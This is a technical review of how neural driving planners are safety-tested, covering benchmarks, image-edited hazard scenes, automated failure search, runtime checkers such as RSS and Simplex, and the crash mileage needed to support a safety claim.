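|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | One four-second plan, with recorded traffic | 95.6 |
| NAVSIM, second version, hard scenes | A plan, then new plans from nearby positions | 57.1 |
| HUGSIM | Continuous driving through reconstructed real streets | 46.7 |
| Bench2Drive | Continuous driving in a computer-game-like world | 96.5 |

The scales differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the same planner, DriveSTA-Scale, scores higher than human drivers on single plans in NAVSIM's first version but completes an average of only 56% of each route on HUGSIM.

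### How well the scores predict closed-loop driving

Wang and colleagues found eight planners with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The rank correlation between total scores on the two benchmarks was 0.90, far higher than the correlation for distance from the human path. A developer can therefore use NAVSIM to reject weak planners with little computation. With only eight planners, however, a few new results could change the correlation considerably.

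The collision score correlated more weakly with the Bench2Drive driving score (0.45) than the progress score did (0.83). One reason is that all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little room to rank them. Another is that the driving score depends heavily on finishing the route. Neither benchmark was checked against the number of serious collisions, which a hazard analysis needs.

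SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight planners but ranked only fifth in closed-loop testing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. This is doubtful because the version of Bench2Drive used for these results excludes speed from the driving score, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also describes. Timeouts could still have contributed.

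Cao and colleagues used a larger sample of 83 planners, 46 of them learned. Pseudo-simulation explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best single-stage test. It needed about 13 plans per scene, while the closed-loop simulator needed 80. But the planners received the exact positions of all objects, so the comparison does not cover errors that begin in the camera images.

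Open-loop error may be a better guide to closed-loop failures when a developer compares versions of one planner. According to Wang and colleagues, Waymo found that the two fall together in a regular way as a single family of models grows. The relationship does not hold between different designs.

Closed-loop scores can mislead too. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software that turns a planned path into steering in Bench2Drive ignores the planner under certain conditions and steers towards the next point on the route. In some scenarios this happens for more than half of all frames. When the researchers switched this behaviour off and repeated ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8 and its success rate from 30% to zero, while VAD's score hardly changed. A dummy that used no sensors and followed the route at a constant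 18 km/h scored 48.6.

The finding comes from only ten routes and two older planners, but it matters for any simulated safety test. At the roadworks, the next route point might lie beyond the cones in the closed lane. The steering software could then pull the car back into the lane the planner had just left, or hide a drift the planner would never have corrected. The test software therefore needs its own hazard analysis.

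Simulation can also help locate a weakness. In *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), five planners drove unreliably even though they received the true positions of everything around them. The best had a driving score of 64.7 and a success rate of 36%, well below the leading camera-based planners. The comparison is not exact because the camera-based planners learned from different demonstrations.

### Adding hazards to recorded scenes

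Recorded drives look real but contain few dangerous moments. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds hazards to nuScenes recordings by editing the images. Its 21 tasks fall into six families: sudden emergence, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle; lane blockage; conflicts when passing through a gap; signals and rules; intersections; and damaged road surfaces.

A vision-language model identifies which of the 850 scenes suit each task. An image editor then inserts the hazard into every camera view that should show it, and another check removes implausible results. This left 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. People inspected 168 of them and accepted 163.

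The human driver's path is useless as a reference here, because it may run straight through the new hazard. Luo and colleagues instead mark a region on the ground that the car must not enter. The unsafe rate is the share of scenes in which the planned path enters it. Clearance compliance also considers distance. A path that enters the region scores 0, and any other path scores

min(d / d_safe, 1),

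where d is its smallest distance from the region and d_safe is the required distance. If the car should stay one metre from a hole and passes at 60 centimetres, it scores 0.6. A further measure, path change, is the average distance between the paths planned for the original and the edited scene.

The fourth column of the table is clearance compliance divided by the share of paths that stayed out of the region, which gives the average clearance score of those paths alone.

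| Planner | Unsafe rate | Clearance compliance | Compliance of paths outside the region | Path change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 96% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 93% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 91% | 1.68 m |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 70% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 57% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 57% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 62% | 1.25 m |

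Luo and colleagues describe three failure patterns. Some planners keep nearly the same path as before and drive into the hazard. Others react, but by too little or in the wrong direction, which explains how Impromptu VLA can change its path the most and still have an unsafe rate of 79%. In the remaining cases, the path stays out of the region but passes too close to it. Judging by the table, this third pattern is common for AutoVLA, OmniDrive and DrivoR and rare for ST-P3.

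These patterns need different fixes. A planner that keeps the same path when it reaches a row of barrels may not have detected them, or may be extrapolating its own speed. A planner that swerves the wrong way has detected something but produced a bad path. An engineer can't distinguish these failures from a failed test alone, but can start to by comparing the two paths.

Ordinary benchmarks poorly predicted these results. On unedited nuScenes scenes, VAD's planned paths collide about 0.2% of the time. ST-P3, the best planner in the table, has the largest open-loop error in Li and colleagues' comparison. DrivoR, the worst in the table, scores 93.7 on NAVSIM.

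An unsafe rate of 80% may overstate how often a car would crash, because the test uses a single plan and a planner might react in the next frame as the hazard gets closer. Edited images may also contain small flaws that confuse a network. In addition, 850 is the number of scenes in the nuScenes training and validation sets combined, so planners trained on nuScenes had probably seen many of the original scenes together with the human's path, which would encourage them to repeat it. Closed-loop tests of the same hazards would show how much these effects matter.

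### Searching for failures automatically

Engineers who write scenarios by hand tend to find the failures they expect. A guided search starts from simple scenarios, changes them at random and keeps the variants that bring the car closest to failure. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied guided search to Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo's planner is conventional code, which makes it a useful comparison with a neural planner.

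The researchers first read the code to find the situations it distinguishes, such as following a lane or making an emergency stop, and the possible transitions between them. They could test 30 of the 80 transitions. They combined those 30 with 32 ways one other vehicle could move, and obtained 712 starting scenarios. The search then varied the other vehicle's position, movement and speed. It favoured variants in which the car came close to that vehicle, strayed from the centre of its lane or pointed away from the lane's direction.

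In 20,635 tests, the search found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour. Kim and colleagues sorted them by hand into 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown. At most 113 of the 520 were collisions. In most of the others, the car stood still or failed to complete a trip or emergency manoeuvre. In a separate nine-hour comparison on a single desktop computer, the search found ten distinct failures and random testing found four.

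Because Apollo's code is readable, the researchers could trace failures to their root causes. In one case, a car failed to change lanes because Apollo allowed the change only if the centres of the two lanes were less than 3.8 metres apart, and on this map they were 3.88 metres apart. The researchers patched this and three other causes, and the failures disappeared without obvious side effects.

Most of the search method would work on a neural planner, because the search needs only a simulator and a definition of failure, but analyzing the failures afterwards would be much harder. Kim and colleagues reduced 520 failures to 15 causes with the help of Apollo's internal messages, such as its reason for stopping. An end-to-end model produces no such messages, so a team might have no way to tell how many different causes its failures have.

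Code coverage would also stop being a useful measure for a typical neural planner. The tests ran 84% of the functions in the relevant parts of Apollo's planner and 63% of the decisions. They also showed that one stage of a right turn never ran, because the car was always above a speed threshold. In such a neural planner, nearly every layer runs on every image, so a single test would give almost complete coverage without showing what the planner does in any other situation.

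Kim and colleagues describe three earlier searches for failures. One varied the routes of nearby vehicles, another varied road conditions and terrain, and a third placed harmless objects near the road to make a planner stop unnecessarily. Each search can find only the kinds of failure that its variations can cause.

### Unfamiliar conditions and the step to the road

A planner may pass every test and then encounter a city, type of weather or camera that was not in its training data, which engineers call distribution shift. Li and colleagues list tests in unfamiliar cities as a separate kind of evaluation because these tests measure a different property than NAVSIM and Bench2Drive do. A high score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a planner will work in a new city.

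Cao and colleagues found that putting the car in an unusual position lowered one planner's score far more than imperfect images did. They tested a planner trained on real images on rendered ones. With images rendered from the car's original position, the planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0, although the planner's internal map of the scene became clearly less accurate. With images rendered from displaced positions, the score fell to 44.2, even though the map was almost as accurate as before.

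Weather is harder to study with this method. Before building the benchmark, Cao and colleagues removed scenes in which water droplets or lens flare badly affected the cameras, because the reconstruction needs clean images. This is sensible for comparing planners fairly, but it leaves a serious gap for hazard analysis, since low sun and a wet lens are typical triggering conditions.

Even a change in a non-camera input can affect a model's performance. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the next route point is about 5 metres ahead of the car in Bench2Drive's training data but roughly ten times as far away in the test. Restoring the training distance raised VAD's score from 52.5 to 59.3 and UniAD's from 19.8 to 26.1. A car maker could cause a similar mismatch by moving a camera or replacing a map supplier, without changing the network.

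Planners do not always rank the same way in different simulators. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which recreates real traffic in simulation, UniAD was the best of five planners in closed loop, ahead of VAD, but VAD was far ahead of UniAD in Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' corrected test. The planner versions may have differed, but a safety case that relied on either result alone would be fragile.

The link between simulation and real roads is even weaker. The correlations above compare one simulated test with another, and Cao and colleagues state that they do not claim a correlation with real vehicles' performance. A developer can check this link for its own planner by rebuilding real incidents and near misses in the simulator. If the simulated car does not repeat what the real one did, its successes in the simulator are also less trustworthy.

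### Situations missing from the catalogue

A lack of new failures in testing is an unreliable sign that developers can stop searching area 3, because one search method may stop finding new failures while others remain undiscovered. In the SafePlanner comparison, random testing found nothing new after the third hour, although the same software had at least six more kinds of failure. A version of the SafePlanner search without its selection step was still finding new failures after the full version had stopped finding them.

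Statistics can help within the limits of a test. A common estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind at

(kinds seen exactly once) / (all failures seen).

In the full set of SafePlanner results, the rarest of the 15 causes appeared twice, so the estimate is zero. The formula assumes independent samples, but a guided search does not produce them. The greater problem is that every test included only one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction as the car. The scenarios had no roadworks, so running more of them could not have revealed a failure at a lane closure.

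Testing on a catalogue of hazards can still reveal weaknesses that extend beyond it. Luo and colleagues break down clearance compliance by hazard family for four of their seven planners. AutoVLA scored between 10% and 13% in all six families, Impromptu VLA between 18% and 20%, and ST-P3 between 17% and 25%. DrivoR varied about threefold, from 2.6% for gaps to 8.3% for damaged road surfaces, but even its best result was poor. Such low scores across very different hazards suggest a general weakness, which would probably also affect hazard families missing from the catalogue.

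Good results would support a weaker conclusion, because developers train on the hazards they list. A planner that handles cones, barrels and barriers may have learned to recognize only those three objects, rather than closed lanes in general. A developer could test this by removing every example of barrels from the training data and then testing the planner on barrels. If it leaves the closed lane as reliably for barrels as for cones, that is some reason to expect it to do so for a type of marker that no catalogue lists.

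## Tests of independent checkers and fallback planners

Developers may not find every dangerous situation before release, so the car needs protection against the ones they miss. A common solution is a checker, a separate component that examines each path from the neural planner and can accept, correct or replace it before the car follows it. If the planner misreads a row of barrels, the checker could still prevent a collision, provided that it does not misread them too.

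### Moving the strict requirement to the checker

The design goes back to the Simplex architecture for control systems. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes its two layers. The complex layer performs well, but engineers can't verify it. A simple layer that they can verify monitors it and takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state.

If ASIL decomposition assigns the checker the full ASIL C for the roadworks, the safety team has to show that the checker detects every path into the cones in time and responds safely. The team no longer has to show that a model with millions of weights produces a good path at every closure.

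An earlier version, Perception Simplex, illustrates what engineers can prove about a simple layer. Its obstacle detector is a classical algorithm that groups lidar points and has no learned parts. Under stated conditions, it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, which are invented values. For a cone 75 centimetres tall, the guarantee ends at 55 metres. A car that reacts in one second and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 62 km/h, so the proof would not cover the cones at 120 km/h.

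Perception Simplex can only respond with a full stop, which makes the car overcautious. Bansal and colleagues therefore have the safety layer send the violated constraint back to the planner, which then generates a new path. The car stops only if the new path also fails the checks. At the roadworks, the planner could change lanes instead. They prove that the chosen action always satisfies the constraints, assuming that the checks are sound and that the car starts in a state from which a safe action exists.

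### Rules for a safe distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed the best-known rules for such a checker, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules turn common-sense principles, such as not hitting anyone from behind, into formulas. They are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but they cannot guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it.

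The formula for following another vehicle covers a bad case. The vehicle in front suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind keeps accelerating during its response time and only then brakes. The smallest safe distance is

d = max{0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v_f²/(2b₂)}.

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the highest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at a rate of at least b₁, and the front car at no more than b₂. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while braking.

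For two cars travelling at 120 km/h, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b₁ = 4 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 33 + 1 + 156 − 69 = 121 metres. Drivers who keep a two-second gap are 67 metres apart, so this checker would brake in ordinary traffic. If the engineers can rely on their own car to brake at 6 m/s², the safe distance falls to 69 metres.

When the gap is too small, the car must make a "proper response" by braking at b₁ or more from the end of the response time until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A proof by induction shows that the car never hits the vehicle in front, because every dangerous period begins at a safe distance and the response ends it without a collision.

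The proof fails if the front vehicle brakes harder than b₂. Engineers could set b₂ to infinity, but the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep 190 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set values such as b₂, because they determine what a driver may assume about others. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, notes that proper responses can make the ride less comfortable and use more fuel.

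The RSS formula also needs correct distances and speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and call for at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. A developer who adds RSS to a monolithic model would have to build those subsystems too.

### Correcting a command

A checker can also adjust the planner's command instead of replacing it. One method uses a control barrier function, a function h of the car's state that stays at or above zero while the car is safe. For the cones, h could be

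h = d − v²/(2b),

where d is the distance to the first cone, v is the speed and b is the available braking. It gives the distance that would be left after a full stop. The checker allows h to shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero: dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α sets how quickly. For this h, the acceleration u must satisfy

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At 120 km/h, with b = 4 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, a car 200 metres from the cones must brake at 0.3 m/s² or more. If it is still travelling at 120 km/h when it is 150 metres away, it must brake at 3.3 m/s² or more. The checker then picks the permitted command closest to the planner's. This makes early corrections gentle. On a wet road, however, the real b may be much lower than the engineers assumed.

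In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) describe a guard that also chooses the nearest permitted command, but with simpler limits. Its five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering. They attached it to TFv6, an end-to-end model, and tested it on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, but one uses unfamiliar objects or layouts.

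With the guard, the success rate on the unfamiliar routes rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. On the familiar routes, success fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%. The figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard, and those with it come from the researchers' own runs, so some of the change could be due to differences between the runs rather than the guard.

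The car also drove too slowly on 92% of the unfamiliar routes, up from 72%, and timed out more often, so the benchmark's driving score hardly changed. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues blame the score, because a car that crashes late in a route can score higher than one that waits. That is a good argument when the car is waiting at a junction, but stopping in a motorway lane can cause a crash, so a safety team would have to count some stops as hazards.

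### Monitors for uncertainty and unfamiliar scenes

Some monitors do not check the path at all. They look for signs that the planner may be unreliable. *AutoAgent0*, a 2026 paper on runtime checks, includes an uncertainty monitor for SparseDriveV2, a planner that scores many candidate paths. *AutoAgent0* (2026) combines the margin between the two best scores with the normalised entropy of the best 32,

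H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 32,

where pᵢ is candidate i's share of the total score. H is 1 if all candidates are equally good and near 0 if one is far ahead. The monitor slows the car after three high readings in a row. In one test, the warning did not last that long and the car hit a pedestrian.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists other signals. One is the error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar images, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar scene. These signals need no list of hazards, which makes them attractive for area 3. But unfamiliar scenes are often harmless, and a planner can be confidently wrong in a familiar one. The paper's own monitor compares a vision-language-action model's written reasoning with its path. It could catch a model that writes "change lanes" and drives straight on, but it would miss one that writes "keep lane" and drives into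 the cones, because the reasoning matches the path.

### Switching to a second planner

A fallback planner can do more than brake. The October 2026 study *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* pairs TransFuser++, an end-to-end network that normally drives the car, with a fallback planner that uses model predictive control (MPC). An MPC planner simulates how the car would move under different commands, picks the sequence with the best score and repeats the calculation moments later.

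The checker computes a risk field, a map on which each object is a hill whose height and width depend on the object's type. Hand-written rules raise the risk for ambulances, wrong-way lanes and junctions where the car must give way. If the highest risk along the network's path exceeds 0.7, the MPC planner takes over and searches the same map for a low-risk path.

The researchers tested one kind of danger, a car or ambulance running a red light. They varied its speed, the junction and the distance at which the scenario began, for a total of 160 runs.

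| Result in 160 runs | TransFuser++ alone | With checker and MPC planner | Newer TFv6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with the other vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| Collision with the roadside | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Left the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Vehicle collisions fell by 89%. Total collisions, including roadside ones, fell by 75%, from 48 to 12. In the seven new collisions, the MPC planner steered away from the other vehicle more sharply than the car could follow, and the car hit a tree or fence. The newer network had fewer collisions in total without any checker.

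The system also ran slower than real time. TransFuser++ plans only about 12.5 metres ahead, so at 50 km/h the checker receives less than a second of the planned path. It would need a much longer path for motorway roadworks.

The checker is not independent either. It uses the object positions that TransFuser++ detected, together with exact speeds and lane positions from the simulator. If the network overlooks an ambulance, the ambulance is also missing from the checker's map. The researchers say that a separate perception system was outside the scope of their work. The study therefore supports the switching method and the rules, but not the claim that the second planner would catch the first one's perception errors.

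### False alarms and missed alarms

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how often their checker, Argus, takes over unnecessarily. Argus predicts the next three seconds, looks for collisions, missed stop signals and dangerous stalling, and hands control to a rule-based driver if it finds any. On Bench2Drive, it raised UniAD's success rate from 14% to 40% when it used cameras, and to 52% when it received the true positions of everything. No planner successfully completed any of 20 longer routes, with or without Argus.

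Averaged over three planners, Argus took over before 94% of violations, but 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. The researchers also varied how much evidence Argus needed before taking over from UniAD:

| Frames that must show a hazard | Takeovers that were necessary | Violations preceded by a takeover | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 4 of 5 | 67% | 100% | 60% |
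| 8 of 10 | 60% | 50% | 20% |

The test covered only ten routes, but the pattern makes sense because a checker that reacts to a single frame interrupts good driving, while one that waits too long misses real hazards. Wang and colleagues accept more false alarms because a missed violation is worse. How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on the road. If a checker examines ten paths a second and wrongly brakes once in a million checks, it brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours. In slow city traffic this may only annoy passengers, but on a motorway a lorry close behind may hit the car.

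*AutoAgent0* compares several checkers, each paired with the same SparseDriveV2 planner, on 160 Fail2Drive routes. Its own system combines a rule-based checker with a language model that proposes manoeuvres, such as reversing to make room.

| Added to SparseDriveV2 | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| RSS braking | 69.5 | 55.6% |
| MPC that changes only the speed | 67.7 | 48.8% |
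| MPC that also steers | 62.7 | 56.3% |
| Uncertainty monitor | 67.6 | 46.3% |
| *AutoAgent0* | 80.7 | 83.8% |

The comparison is unfair to RSS. In the alternative systems, a correction replaced the planner's path only if it had a better overall score, which rewards progress. In one run, the RSS correction was to brake for crossing animals, which the original rules make compulsory, but the planner's path scored higher and the car hit the animals.

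The paper's tests of individual components are more informative. With only rule-based checks and braking, collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%, because the car often had no alternative to stopping. Better detection of the surroundings lowered collisions to 0.050 and raised the success rate to 74.0%. When the language model could also choose manoeuvres, the success rate rose to 83.4%, but collisions nearly tripled, to 0.145. A developer with a strict safety target might prefer the version without manoeuvre selection, even though it stops more often.

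Its checker also has a threshold, and a small test on 34 routes compared different settings. The strictest setting eliminated collisions but left 12 routes unfinished at the time limit. The chosen setting had 0.059 collisions per route and left two routes unfinished.

Braking can be the wrong response. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a scenario from real driving logs in which a system avoided a collision by speeding up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and clearing the conflict area, which a checker that can only brake could not have done. However, the method uses another neural network to make small changes to the planner's path, and its developers would have to verify that network too.

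### DriveSafer and guidance inside the planner

In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) tried to prevent the worst failures of DiffusionDrive, a planner that generates paths by refining random noise. They first trained it with extra penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to others and moving jerkily. While driving, the system takes the planner's first choice of path and creates variants with small changes in direction, speed and position. It adds the planner's second and third choices, scores them all for safety and picks the best.

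On NAVSIM, the number of scenes with a score of zero fell from 653 to 340 out of 12,146, or from 5.4% to 2.8%. A scene scores zero if the car collides, leaves the drivable area or drives in the wrong direction. Most of the improvement came from the car leaving the drivable area less often, with such failures falling from 448 to 154. The collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. Sural and Rajkumar report only the combined result, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training and how much from choosing among paths.

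Sural and Rajkumar call DriveSafer "safety guidance". It is not an independent check, because the same network proposes the paths and predicts where other vehicles will go. If the network misses a pedestrian, every variant may look safe. DriveSafer also has no separate fallback for when all the variants are bad. The map is a separate source of information, which may explain why road departures fell so much, but it would not help at new roadworks because it would still mark the closed lane as drivable. DriveSafer is a sensible way to improve a planner that also has a checker.

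### How much a shared cause costs

Suppose the planner misses one hazard in 1,000, and so does the checker. If their failures are independent, both miss the same hazard once in a million. Now let a share β of each part's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as low sun or a type of barrier missing from all the recordings. With p = 1/1,000, the probability that both fail is

βp + [(1 − β)p]².

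| Share of failures with a common cause | Both parts miss the hazard |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

If a planner and its checker each fail in 1 of 1,000 cases, and a tenth of those failures share a cause, both fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. More than 99% of the joint failures then come from the shared cause, so fixing the checker's other errors barely reduces them.

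*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) suggests that such differences matter for the whole vehicle. In its model, the probability of an accident was very sensitive to the combined failure rate of the driving policy and its safety monitor, even at rates of one in a million to one in 100,000.

A developer can measure the overlap between the planner's failures and the checker's by collecting scenes in which the planner fails and running the checker on them. As in scenario testing, 300 catches in a row would be good evidence that the checker misses fewer than 1% of such scenes. Testing it on random scenes would not show this, because it might do well everywhere except where the planner fails. Argus's results come closest to such a measurement. About 6% of violations occurred without a prior takeover, far more than the 0.1% that independence would require in the example.

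### What the checker can see

The systems differ greatly in how much information they share with the planner.

| System | Where the checker gets its view of the road | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSafer | The planner's own network and a map | Choose another path |
| Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard | The planner's own network and radar returns | Slow the car and limit steering |
| Dual-process study | The planner's detections and perfect simulator data | Plan a new path |
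| Argus | A separate network that uses cameras | Drive by fixed rules |
| *AutoAgent0* | A separate network with extra camera, lidar and radar | Stop, pass, creep or reverse |
| Perception Simplex | A classical algorithm that uses lidar | Stop |

A checker can catch a driving model's error even when the two share some information. In one test of the guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, TFv6 treated a painted wall as open road, but the guard stopped the car because the radar had detected something solid. The radar also feeds TFv6, so a faulty radar could still affect both TFv6 and the guard.

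A separate network helps less if it resembles the planner. Argus and UniAD both perceive the road with BEVFormer, a camera-based network, so both may perform poorly in the same dark or wet scene. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Argus depends on its perception and expect it to improve as perception does. Their formal guarantee assumes accurate perception and covers only the three hazards they defined. Argus's fallback driver also has a braking setting of 20 m/s², about twice what tyres can deliver on a dry road, so the guarantee would not apply to a real car without new values.

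Bansal and colleagues let their safety layer use one learned output, the position of the lanes. They write that safety standards normally forbid this because errors could spread from the learned layer. They allow it under formal conditions and treat lane detection as independent of obstacle detection if neither uses the other's output. In an end-to-end model, however, both outputs can come from the same layers. They would still count as independent under this definition, even though an error in the shared layers could corrupt both.

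### Hazards a checker cannot express

A checker can only reject a path that breaks one of its rules. The Waymo cars in the May 2026 recall drove between the cones and into closed lanes. A checker that only tests for collisions might have accepted those paths, because a car can pass between two cones without hitting either. Wang and colleagues also leave out sensor faults and control delays. They say that developers could add further hazards to Argus, but someone would have to think of each hazard first, as in any hazard analysis.

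Rules can also have gaps that only a close reading reveals. With SparseDriveV2, *AutoAgent0* checks whether a path ends on a permitted lane, but it doesn't check the points in between. A path that cut across a closed area and ended in an open lane could pass this check. The checker also adds several safety terms into one score, so a path that comes too close to another vehicle can pass if it scores well on the other terms. It rejects any path that comes too close to a pedestrian, whatever the other terms. UniSTPA's runtime monitors, which also judge whether a path is reasonable, would need the same scrutiny.

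An engineer could add a rule that treats the gap between neighbouring cones as a wall, but the checker would then have to recognise every kind of marker that road crews use. The lidar algorithm in Perception Simplex detects objects without identifying them, so it cannot apply this rule. A learned detector could, but engineers cannot verify it in the same way, and it may fail on the same unfamiliar barrier as the planner. Developers can reduce that overlap by training the detector on different recordings and giving it different sensors, and they can measure the remaining overlap by testing the detector on closures where the planner has already failed.

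## Crash records and investigations of deployed vehicles

Deployed cars provide more direct evidence of safety than simulated tests do. Their mileage and crash counts indicate how often they injure people, and official investigators sometimes establish why.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

Suppose a fleet causes r deaths per mile on average, and the deaths are independent of one another. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e⁻ʳⁿ. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below r has to drive far enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

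e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate that low, which would take a hundred cars more than 12 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

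The figure has hardly changed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which gives 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, which would raise the requirement to 303 million. But the full-year rate is a better basis for the calculation because the first quarter can be unusually safe. In 2014, the rate rose from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the fourth.

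A large fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier mileage estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with up to ten fatal crashes. The Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, gives the following distances at the 2025 rate.

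| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below the US average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 5 | 956 million |
| 10 | 1.54 billion |

A developer needs more miles to support a stronger claim. To show that a fleet has less than half the average death rate, a developer would need 545 million miles without a death. To measure the rate to within 20%, the developer would need to record about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty after n deaths is roughly 1.96/√n. At the 2016 death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the fleet of a hundred cars.

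In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 email discussion among safety engineers, one contributor questioned the assumption of only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the same distance in 14 years. The correction is fair, and car makers with millions of customers could do it faster. However, those miles would all be evidence about one system only if the system stayed the same, and few developers would leave a neural planner unchanged for 14 years.

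### What a retrained planner inherits

A fleet that drives 150 million miles a year needs almost two years to drive 272 million miles on one software version. If its developer retrains the planner every six weeks, each version collects about 17 million miles. If no one dies in that distance, the developer can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below 17 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the US average.

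The developer would therefore like to count the miles driven by earlier versions. This is possible if there is good evidence that the new version is at most k times as dangerous as the old one. Suppose the old version drove n₁ miles without a death and the new one n₂. If the new version's death rate is r, the old version's rate was at least r/k. The chance of seeing no deaths with either version is then at most

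e^(−r(n₂ + n₁/k)),

so the developer needs n₂ + n₁/k ≥ 3/r. In effect, each old mile counts as 1/k of a new one. With 200 million old miles and k = 1, the new version needs 72 million miles of its own. With k = 2, it needs 172 million, and with k = 10, it needs 252 million, so the old record is then almost worthless.

Justifying k is difficult because the new version has driven too few miles for its own crashes to establish the value. Engineers can gather some evidence through replay, in which they run recorded drives through both versions in simulation and study the drives where the cars behave differently. If the two versions behave the same in nearly all the recorded drives, the old record remains relevant to the situations in those drives. The simulator has to be realistic enough for this comparison, and the recordings have to contain the situations that the retraining affected. For example,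 drives without barrels will not reveal a change that matters only at closures marked with barrels.

Developers can also release the new version to a small part of the fleet and compare events that are far more common than deaths, such as hard braking. An event that occurs once every 10,000 miles will occur about 100 times in a million miles, so engineers would quickly notice if its rate doubled. This helps only if the frequent event tends to rise and fall with serious crashes. For example, a drop in hard braking could mean that the planner drives more smoothly or that it no longer detects cones.

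Regulators have begun to ask about differences between software versions. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA asks the company to compare its driver assistance system across versions and to define "regressions", a term Tesla's engineers often use in internal documents. In software engineering, the term usually means that something that worked in an earlier version has become worse.

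### Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) repeats Waymo's claim that its robotaxis have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. By August 2026 the company had counted more than 200 million driverless miles. At the US average rate, human drivers would cause about 2.2 deaths over that distance. That is too few for a useful comparison, so serious crashes, which are more frequent, are a better outcome to count.

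Suppose, as an invented example, that Waymo's cars had two serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 40, a 95% reduction. Because a count as small as two can vary a lot by chance, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 82% to 99%. The exact percentage would be doubtful, but chance could not explain the difference.

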